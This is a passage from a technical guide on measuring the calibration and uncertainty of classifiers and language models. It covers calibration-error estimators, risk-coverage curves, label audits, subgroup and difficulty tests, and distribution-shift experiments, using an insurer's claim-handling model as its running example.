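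Rescaling the scores would not add the missing resolution, just as it could not help model A. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking in experiments on images and text. Better ranking requires new information, such as other models' predictions or features of the input.

The split also reveals defects that the total hides. In the traffic-sign study by Groß and colleagues, a classifier voted over successive images of the same sign, and they compared several ways to estimate the uncertainty of the vote:

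| Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Variance minus resolution | Unreliability | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.0498 | 0.0487 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Product over all images | 0.0490 | 0.0434 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Highest over all images | 0.0588 | 0.0488 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with extra factors | 0.0356 | 0.0346 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The product of the uncertainties has a slightly better Brier score than the current image's uncertainty, but its overconfidence is more than a hundred times as large. The highest uncertainty has the worst Brier score and the worst unreliability, but almost all of that unreliability is underconfidence. A car that relied on it would brake or hand over to the driver too often, which is much less dangerous than trusting a misread sign. A tester with a safety requirement should therefore report overconfidence separately.

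### Why the calibration error misleads

ECE is the most common calibration figure, but it has several faults as a measurement.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is too high on average in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers, each at 80% confidence. The ECE is zero only if exactly eight are right, which happens 30% of the time. Otherwise, chance pushes the success rate above or below 80%, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. Over many such tests, it averages 9.7 percentage points. With 1,000 answers per test, it would still average 1 point.

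Using more bins makes this worse, because each bin has fewer cases. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the effect for a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K equal bins and n cases, the average squared gap is about K/(6n). For ten bins and 100 cases, this is 0.017, equivalent to a gap of 13 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the gap falls to 1.3 points.

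The bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on ten image classifiers. They estimated the true calibration error by fitting smooth curves to each classifier's results. The method with the lowest estimated true error also had the lowest ECE, computed the usual way with 15 equal-width bins, for only three of the ten classifiers.

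ECE can also be too low, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Suppose the insurer's top bin contains 100 claims at 90% confidence, of which the model gets 98 right, and 100 claims at 98% confidence, of which it gets 90 right. The mean score and the success rate are both 94%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every score in it is wrong by eight points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found signs of this in a recalibrated image classifier. With 15 bins the calibration error appeared to be about 2%, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

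ECE often rises with the number of bins, because finer bins reveal errors that cancel out in wider ones and also add noise. The rise alone doesn't show which effect is responsible. Binning is harder still for language models, because their stated confidence takes so few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and most of the model's stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100. The paper also reports that ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, since moving a boundary slightly can shift a large group of answers into another bin. The tester can avoid this by treating each stated value as its own bin.

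No estimator solves the problem completely when scores are continuous. Hardly any two cases then have the same score, so the true success rate could rise and fall between neighbouring scores without this being visible in the data. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that no method can be accurate for every possible model, however many cases the tester has. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) likewise shows that a test can detect miscalibration only if the success rate changes smoothly enough with the score, which is a reasonable assumption for most classifiers.

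### Better estimates and their error bars

The simplest improvement is to give every bin the same number of cases. Classifiers tend to give most inputs high scores, so bins of equal width put most cases in the top bins and leave the rest nearly empty. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, bins with equal counts reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried.

A debiased estimator removes the effect of chance within each bin. Squaring a bin's average error multiplies every case's error, y − c, by every other case's error and also by itself. The products of an error with itself are never negative, even if the model is calibrated, so the estimator leaves them out:

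T = (1/n) Σ_k [1/(n_k − 1)] Σ_{a≠b} (y_a − c_a)(y_b − c_b).

T estimates the squared calibration error. For the ten answers at 80% confidence, T is 0.04 if all ten are right and −0.018 if eight are. If the system is calibrated, T averages zero over many tests. To express the error in percentage points, a tester sets negative values to zero and takes the square root.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a sweep, which increases the number of equal-sized bins as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. The sweep was more accurate than the debiased estimator for realistic, miscalibrated models but less accurate for perfectly calibrated ones. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration figures.

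Chatterjee and Barber estimate calibration error without bins. They sort the cases by score, multiply each case's error by the next case's error, and divide the sum of these products by the number of cases. The result is close to the true squared calibration error if neighbouring cases have nearly the same true gap, and on average it never exceeds that error. For four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, it was substantially closer than the binned estimates to a reference estimate from 50,000 reviews.

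Each estimate also needs an interval, usually computed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases with replacement and recalculates the figure each time. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) simulated nearly calibrated models and found that nominal 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true calibration error much less than 90% of the time. With n test cases, the estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a calibrated model but only 1/√n for a miscalibrated one, so they derived an interval that allows for both cases. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while theirs ran from 0 to 8.3%, which is compatible with perfect calibration.

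A tester can use a hypothesis test to check whether a calibrated model could have produced the results. The tester simulates outcomes in which each answer is right with its stated probability, calculates the calibration error, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the model's actual error is larger than 950 of the simulated ones, the tester rejects calibration at the 5% level. Khaitan and colleagues did a similar calculation without bins. If the 87 forecasts had been calibrated and the problems independent, the probability of nine or fewer successes would have been about 10⁻²⁴.

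But passing such a test means little if the sample is small. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues with evenly spread scores, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10 points could be detected. The insurer's 600 decisions are enough to show that at most 2% are wrong, but far too few to show that the scores are accurate to within 2 points. It should therefore base its release decision on the errors it counts, not on an error rate estimated from the scores.

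All of these figures evaluate only the score for the answer the model chose. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnosis system that gives a benign tumour a probability of 50% and an aggressive cancer 10%, where the doctor needs the 10% to be right as well. If the insurer uses the probability of "refuse" to look for fraud among claims the model would pay, it must check the calibration of that probability separately.

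### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk against the share of cases that the system answers, for every possible threshold. To draw it, the tester sorts the cases from the highest score to the lowest and calculates the error rate among the first 1%, the first 2% and so on. For the insurer's claims, the selective risk is 1% at 80% coverage, where the high scores end, and rises to the overall error rate of 8% at full coverage.

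Rabanser and Papernot compare risk-coverage curves with the curve for a perfect ordering, which puts every correct answer before every wrong one. For a model that is right on 92% of cases, the perfect curve stays at zero up to 92% coverage, then follows 1 − 0.92/coverage, reaching 8% at full coverage. The insurer's curve is 1 percentage point above it at 80% coverage. The area between the two curves, called the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, measures in one number how far the ranking is from perfect.

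That number, like the AUROC, averages over thresholds that the insurer will never use. Suppose two models each make 80 errors on 1,000 claims. Model C ranks all its errors below 690 of its 920 correct answers and above the other 230. Model D gives 20 errors its highest scores and the other 60 its lowest. For both models, the correct answer scores higher in 75% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. But at a coverage of 60%, model C makes no errors and model D makes 20 in 600, or 3.3%. Model D can't meet the 2% limit at any useful threshold, because its 20 most confident answers are all wrong. The insurer therefore needs to check the curve near the coverage it intends to use.

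The risk-coverage curve is least precise at low coverage. In a test set of 600 claims, 5% coverage leaves 30 claims, and one error among them raises the risk from zero to 3.3%.

### Intervals for numerical predictions

A model that estimates a repair cost instead of choosing a decision can express its uncertainty as an interval, such as €800 to €1,500 with 90% confidence. Such intervals are calibrated if 90% of them contain the true cost. This share is called interval coverage, which is different from the share of claims the system answers. On 500 independent claims, calibrated 90% intervals would contain the true cost between 437 and 463 times in about 95% of tests. A count of 420 would therefore show that the intervals are too narrow.

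A model can increase its interval coverage by widening its intervals. An interval of €0 to €1 million for every car would almost always contain the true cost but would be useless, so the tester must also report the average width. The interval score combines coverage and width. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true cost falls outside the interval, and lower is better. Like the Brier score, it is proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution they believe the cost follows.

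Overall coverage of 90% can also hide large differences between groups. If a tenth of the claims are large, the intervals could contain the true cost for 94.4% of small claims and only 50% of large ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%. The tester should check large claims separately, since errors there cost the most.

### What the test report should contain

| Figure | Report with it | Error bar |
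|---|---|---|
| Error rate among answered cases | Threshold, coverage, number of cases | Exact binomial bound |
| Reliability diagram | Number of cases in each bin | Exact binomial interval for each bin |
| Mean score minus success rate | Its sign, which shows over- or underconfidence | Standard error |
| Calibration error | Estimator, number and kind of bins | Sun and colleagues' interval, and the range a calibrated model would produce |
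| Brier or logarithmic score | Score of a constant forecast, any cap, and the three parts of the Brier score | Standard error |
| AUROC | Numbers of right and wrong answers | Bootstrap interval |
| Risk-coverage curve | Curve for perfect ordering | Exact binomial bound at a threshold fixed in advance |
| Interval coverage, for numerical predictions | Average width, results for important groups | Exact binomial interval |

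For related claims, the tester should resample whole groups, as Khaitan and colleagues did for the AUROC.

The AUROC and the risk-coverage curve also require labels for claims that the model would pass to staff. The insurer draws about 857 claims to get 600 that the model decides itself. If it labels only those 600, it may have only six errors from which to calculate these measures, whereas all 857 claims would contain about 69.

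Error bars on the reliability diagram keep readers from mistaking the largest gap for the strongest evidence. In the conjecture study, the largest gap is in the top bin, where the model forecast 90% and solved nothing. But that bin holds only one problem, and the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 97.5%, so it is no evidence of overconfidence. In the bin below, the mean forecast was 82.5% and the model solved three of eight problems. The interval there runs from 9% to 76%, which is entirely below the forecast, so eight problems are enough to show overconfidence if they are independent.

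## Tests that expose overconfidence

A model can look well calibrated on ordinary test data and still be badly overconfident on some cases. Easy cases make up most of an ordinary sample, so they dominate the averages, and slight underconfidence on many of them can cancel out severe overconfidence on a few hard ones. To find the overconfidence, testers have to pick out the cases where it is likely and measure calibration on those separately.

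### Calibration by subgroup

Suppose the insurer's model decides 1,000 claims alone and gives each a confidence of 99%:

| Group | Claims | Mean confidence | Correct | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, cars | 800 | 99% | 798 | 99.75% | −0.75 points |
| Typed, household | 150 | 99% | 148 | 98.7% | +0.3 points |
| Handwritten | 50 | 99% | 44 | 88% | +11 points |
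| All | 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 99% | 0 |

The overall gap is zero, and because all the claims fall in one bin, the ECE is zero too. But the model is wrong on 12% of handwritten claims, twelve times the rate its confidence implies and six times the insurer's limit.

The tester should choose the groups before looking at the results, for example by type of claim, form of input, language and amount. With enough groups, some will look bad by chance. If 20 groups of 50 claims all had a true error rate of 1%, there would be a 24% chance that at least one group showed three or more errors. Six errors in 50 claims are much stronger evidence of a real problem, since the exact 95% interval for the error rate is 4.5% to 24%. A tester who notices a suspicious group only after seeing the errors should draw new claims from that group to confirm the finding.

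### Calibration by difficulty

Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 language models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

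Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. For the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

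For the five models in the study that reason at length before answering, overconfidence rose by about 0.17 percentage points for each point of difficulty, meaning the chance that even the best possible guess would miss. The averages don't show this trend, because the models' mean confidence (53.5%) was close to the mean true probability (54.2%). The increase was 0.73 points for the six chat models and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older Anthropic model whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

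A tester who copies this design needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's results. If the insurer called a claim hard whenever the model got it wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on hard claims. Better measures are the number of pages in the claim, the time an assessor needed, or whether two assessors disagreed at first.

Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", and kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. That left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. Dropping hedged replies removes some of the doubt that the test is meant to measure.

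Newer models are still overconfident on hard questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a difficult set of questions about images. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, stated a confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

### Questions nobody can answer

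Testers know the right confidence for an unanswerable question in advance. If a question has four equally plausible options and the tester places the true one at random, a model's expected accuracy is 25%, so any higher average confidence is overconfidence.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfidenceBench, a benchmark that includes 50 such questions among its 200. One asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The other categories, also with 50 questions each, are spatial reasoning, high-precision arithmetic and word lookup, such as finding the fifth word of a chapter in a well-known novel. All questions are multiple choice, and the researchers keep them private so that they don't end up in training data.

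Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right. A refusal counted as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a model couldn't protect its score by refusing hard questions. Some of the results were:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
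| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 matched its Brier score despite being almost seven points less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a far worse Brier score than the human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, although the two were about equally accurate.

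The last five models in the table did worse than the benchmark's calibrated-random baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. This is a strange standard for a model that is right 60% of the time, because a random guesser is wrong three times out of four, which makes its results easier to predict. The last column gives a fairer comparison, in which only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than a constant forecast, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to it.

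The unknowable questions exposed little overconfidence. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them, and most of its overconfidence came from spatial reasoning and word lookup. Models tended to state 25% on the unknowable questions but were right more often than that, so the questions or options probably contained some clues. The prompt also defined 25% as a random guess, which gave models a suitable reply when a question was obviously unanswerable. Word lookup is a harder test because a model trained on text about a novel can produce a word that merely seems familiar.

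The insurer's unanswerable cases should therefore look like ordinary claims. The tester could take 100 claims that the model decided correctly and delete from each the fact that decides it. If the policy began in the month of the damage, for example, that fact could be the date of the damage. An assessor should confirm that nobody could decide the claim from the remaining information. The model should then return a request for documents or a low confidence score. It fails if it still approves or refuses the claim with about the same confidence as before.

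### Agents that rate their own work

A language model agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, so its confidence has to cover the whole chain of actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web research and work with files, and part of tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer.

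The Princeton researchers ran every task five times. They also gave the agents five paraphrases of each instruction, with the abbreviations and typos of real users, and made tool calls fail with 20% probability. In another test, they changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

The repeated runs test whether an agent that succeeds at a task once does so reliably. The researchers score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. Most agents handled the failed tool calls well, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded.

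Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse for some of the newest models. So users of such an agent may know roughly how often it fails without knowing which results to check. On tau-bench, discrimination generally improved, but from a very low level. For most agents, accepting only the tasks with high ratings still worked no better than accepting tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

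These discrimination results are imprecise because the tau-bench figures come from only 26 different tasks. The paper's formula for discrimination also gives no credit for ties, unlike the usual AUROC. If the researchers used the formula as printed, agents that often repeat the same rating look worse than they are.

The study measures the effect of faults and paraphrases only by accuracy. A tester looking for overconfidence should also compare the confidence ratings. If tool failures reduce an agent's success rate from 80% to 60% but its average confidence rating stays at 80%, the ratings don't reflect the extra failures.

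### When the answer key is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was higher on the clean tasks than on the full set, and calibration was better for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task and reports 95% confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that such errors can distort calibration more than accuracy.

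The distortion is greatest among confident answers. Suppose 3% of the insurer's labels are wrong, and the only possible decisions are to pay or to refuse. If the model really errs on 1% of its confident decisions, the measured error rate is

0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.97 ≈ 3.9%.

About three-quarters of these apparent errors are mistakes in the labels, and they make the model seem to exceed the 2% limit. Among doubtful claims with a true error rate of 36%, the same rate of label mistakes raises the measured error rate only to 36.8%.

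When many models make an error on the same example, its label is especially suspect. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image collection that people have relabelled twice. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label, 61% of the labels were wrong. Only 11% of these images were what most people would call hard, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised.

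Expert-written questions have the same problem. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many disciplines. It confirmed 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. On items with a faulty question or answer, the corrections raised the accuracy of eight models by 30 to 40 percentage points on average.

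The insurer can audit its labels as follows:

1. The tester collects all errors above a chosen confidence, along with a random sample of equally confident answers that count as correct.
2. The tester mixes the two groups and removes the labels and the model's answers. Two assessors then decide each claim independently.
3. A third assessor settles disagreements, and may conclude that the file supports more than one decision.
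4. The tester corrects the labels in both directions and reports the results before and after the audit.

Checking only the answers marked wrong can make a model look more accurate than it is. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) inspected only the apparent errors on 100 trivia questions. Of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers that the automatic scoring had rejected, and one concerned a disputed question. Counting the four as correct and dropping the disputed question raised the accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. But the researchers could not find questions on which the model and the answer key were both wrong this way, so the new figure may be too high.

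Auditing only the model's errors could also change the insurer's release decision. The model passes with six errors in 600 decisions and fails with seven, so removing one error can turn a failure into a pass. In a release test, the assessors should decide all 600 claims without seeing the model's answers.

Software can help find suspicious labels in larger collections. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for questions that 114 models answered in an unusual pattern. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had faulty labels. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others from uncorrected mistakes in older benchmarks.

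This kind of search works badly if the labels are systematically wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, describes categories whose boundaries nobody had specified. The same mistakes recur in the training and test data, so a model learns them and is confident in the wrong labels. If the insurer's staff had always refused a certain kind of valid claim, a model trained on their decisions would refuse it too, and the test would count those refusals as correct. To find the error, someone would have to compare the decisions with the policy.

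### Reviewing confident errors one by one

A reviewer reads the file for each confident error that remains after the audit, notes a suspected cause, and checks whether that cause is more common among errors than among equally confident correct answers. In the insurer's table, six of the ten errors are on handwritten claims, which make up only 5% of the total. The cause is still a guess until the tester has checked it on new cases.

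Some errors come from shortcuts, where the model relies on a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, it may approve any claim with a certain repair shop's letterhead. To check, the tester changes only the letterhead and runs the claim again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, similarly shuffled the options in 48 multiple-choice science questions. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answers fell from 50% to 29%. The intervals overlap because there were so few questions, but the model also tended not to choose option D, whatever it contained. Developers can weaken a shortcut by adding training examples in which the feature and the right answer don't go together.

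Other inputs are ambiguous. Of the images that all of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier may have correctly named a different one. If assessors also disagree about a claim, more training on single labels will probably not help. The insurer should either set a rule for such claims or always send them to staff.

The model may also lack a suitable class or similar cases in its training data. A model that can only choose between "car", "bicycle" and "motorcycle" has to misclassify an electric scooter, and its softmax probabilities still add up to 1. Several confident errors on the same unfamiliar kind of object suggest this cause, and a search of the training data can confirm it. The developers can then add the class and examples of it, or the insurer can exclude such claims from automatic decisions.

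### Confident errors that repeat

For a language model, the tester should also rerun each prompt that produced a confident error about ten more times with random sampling switched on. This shows whether a score based on agreement between the answers could have caught the error, since such scores miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

Confident wrong answers are common in small open models. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They asked each model 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability (geometric mean) of at least 95%. Training multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35. Qwen3-8B made 50 before training and 1,768 after. It also gave more confident correct answers, but the share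 of its confident answers that were wrong still rose from 2.6% to 26%.

When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions behind these errors, 68.4% of the errors recurred identically. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 before the training and 0.51 after, barely better than chance. Confident errors were most frequent on fairly obscure subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, so testers can look for them by asking about little-known people and places.

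Reasoning before answering makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their parameters. On one mathematics benchmark, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match from 30% to 49% for the larger model. The chance increased in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the net harm to majority voting was small. But an insurer that uses agreement between answers as a confidence score would find fewer of the remaining errors.

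*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that repeat stay as frequent or become more so. In Ding's study, 53 participants in a university course sampled 50 answers to each of their assigned questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, although Ding notes that some of these questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. In Meyer and colleagues' much smaller test, which included a newer model, two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors recurred in all three further samples.

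A second model can catch some of these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* finds that repeated errors often differ between models, and uses a second model's internal signals to detect them. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. The insurer can get more independent evidence by checking answers against its policy records and having assessors review a random sample of the claims on which the model is most confident.

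## Tests that expose distribution shift

The tests so far measure how well the model performs on claims like those the insurer already has. Next year's claims may come from other regions, phones or brokers, and scores that were accurate in the test may be inaccurate for those claims. Testers can check for this problem by damaging test inputs on purpose, by keeping whole groups of data out of training, or by comparing unlabelled claims from the field with the test set.

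### Damaging the inputs by degrees

The tester blurs the scans of labelled claims slightly and runs the model again, then repeats this with stronger blur. The labels stay valid as long as an assessor could still read the claim, so the same labels work at every strength. The tester then plots accuracy and mean confidence against the strength of the blur. Ideally, the two curves fall together. If accuracy falls faster than confidence, the model is overconfident on blurred scans.

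Some invented results, with the abstention threshold fixed throughout:

| Strength of blur | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Claims decided by the model | Errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 80% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 77% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% | 65% | 4% |
| 5 | 62% | 79% | 50% | 14% |

At strength 3, accuracy has fallen by 12 points but mean confidence by only 6. The model passes more claims to staff, but not enough, and its error rate on the rest is twice the insurer's limit. The insurer could measure the sharpness of incoming scans and send any blurrier than strength 1 to staff.

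In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran this test on a large scale at Google. They compared plain softmax scores with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian methods, which learn a distribution over a network's parameters instead of single values. The data included handwritten digits, two collections of photographs, newsgroup messages and 37 million records of online adverts. They rotated and shifted the digits, and corrupted the photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. In the advert records, they replaced category values at random with increasing probability.

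Good calibration on clean data did not carry over to corrupted data. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across all corrupted versions of three datasets. The first figure in each cell is the median, and the second is the 75th percentile.

| | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.7%, 28.8% | 10.2%, 16.4% | 9.7%, 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9%, 18.0% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 11.3%, 14.9% |
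| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4%, 17.4% | 4.3%, 10.9% | 8.5%, 11.6% |
| Ensemble | 3.7%, 11.0% | 3.2%, 5.3% | 10.0%, 14.1% |

Temperature scaling helped on photographs under mild corruption but much less under strong corruption, and on the adverts it made calibration worse. Ensembles held up best on photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On the adverts, ensembles were no better calibrated than plain softmax, although their Brier scores were better at most levels of shift. One of the Bayesian methods clearly beat the others on shifted digits but was hard to get working on larger tasks, so results on a toy problem are a poor basis for choosing a method.

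Later work supports the main finding and suggests that artificial corruption is the easier test. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, measured the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. For a classifier of small photographs tested under 95 artificial corruptions, the gap averaged 32.6 points with raw softmax scores and 6.5 points after temperature scaling. For a skin-lesion classifier tested on data from seven other institutions, it averaged 20.8 points before scaling and 11.0 after. A temperature fitted on the original data removed 80% of the gap under artificial corruption but less than half of it at the new institutions. The two classifiers differ in other ways, but a hospital shouldn't rely on a corruption test alone.

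### Holding out hospitals, regions or months

If the tester splits records at random, every hospital in the test set also appears in the training set. A model that has learned the quirks of each hospital's camera will score better on this test than it would at a new hospital. The tester can avoid this by keeping all records from some hospitals out of training. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues did this with skin lesions and brain scans. For the brain scans, they used 88 cases from one scanner for development and 565 cases from 12 other scanners for the test.

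*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides a dataset for such tests, with tasks in weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle movement prediction. The weather part has 10 million records from September 2018 to September 2019. The training records come from tropical, dry and mild climates and end in early April. The shifted test records come from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July.

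An ensemble of ten models predicted the type of precipitation correctly for 68.2% of familiar test records and 46.7% of shifted ones. Always guessing the most common type would have been right for 37.9% of the familiar records and 30.0% of the shifted ones, so the ensemble's advantage over this guess shrank from 30 percentage points to 17. Single models averaged 44.5% on the shifted records, so combining the models recovered only a small part of the loss.

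Climate and season changed together in this test, so the result doesn't show which change made the model perform worse. The insurer could hold out one region in one test and the latest three months in another. It should also keep a separate, milder shifted set for development, as the dataset does, because a held-out region is no longer new once developers have tuned a model on it.

Malinin and colleagues assess accuracy and uncertainty together. They replace the model's predictions with correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, as if a human had taken over those cases, and track the remaining error. The error falls quickly if the model's most uncertain predictions are also the ones it gets wrong. This test suits the insurer, which can tolerate a less accurate model in a new region as long as the additional cases it would get wrong are sent to staff.

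The number of sites limits what such a test can establish. Seven hospitals provide only seven examples of how a new site can differ, however many images each contributes, so the average result across them may be a poor predictor of the result at an eighth.

### Robots that remove stickers from laptops

*Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (Lu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) tested an industrial system on new and altered images. The Danish Technological Institute develops robots that clean used laptops for resale. A neural network finds stickers on the laptops, and a wrong detection can lead the robot to damage a laptop's surface.

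The researchers ran six detectors on 150 real photographs and on 150 synthetic images from each of the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. They checked by hand that the synthetic images looked realistic. An attack algorithm then altered every image ten times to make the detectors fail, which gave 1,500 altered images per set. To measure uncertainty, the researchers used Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs per image, at nine dropout rates from 10% to 50%. They grouped detections of the same object and calculated how much the class probabilities and box corners varied.

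Four of the six detectors were almost perfect on the real photographs but did worse on the synthetic images. The other two, SSD300 and SSDLite, did better on the synthetic images. Faster R-CNN v2 was the most accurate detector overall and held its accuracy best on altered images. The study recommends RetinaNet v2 because it showed the least uncertainty on most measures.

That recommendation is doubtful. On the Stable Diffusion images, at dropout rates below 20%, the two RetinaNet detectors were the least accurate of the six, yet their class probabilities showed the least uncertainty. This combination is overconfidence, which counts against a detector.

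The correlations between uncertainty and accuracy are more useful. For all six detectors, images with higher entropy in the class probabilities tended to have lower accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.16 to −0.53. Variation in box position was similarly related to accuracy for every detector except SSD300. Correlations of this size can help a tester choose images to inspect, but many bad detections will still look certain. Disagreement between the 20 runs about the class was useless because it stayed below 1.5% and didn't correlate with accuracy. The grouping required at least three detections of an object, so the uncertainty figures leave out stickers that a detector almost always missed.

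The institute's own photographs showed mainly Lenovo laptops in clean conditions, with stickers in the usual places. Lu, Ali and colleagues suggest using high uncertainty to decide which other brands and sticker positions to photograph next.

### Comparing field data with test data

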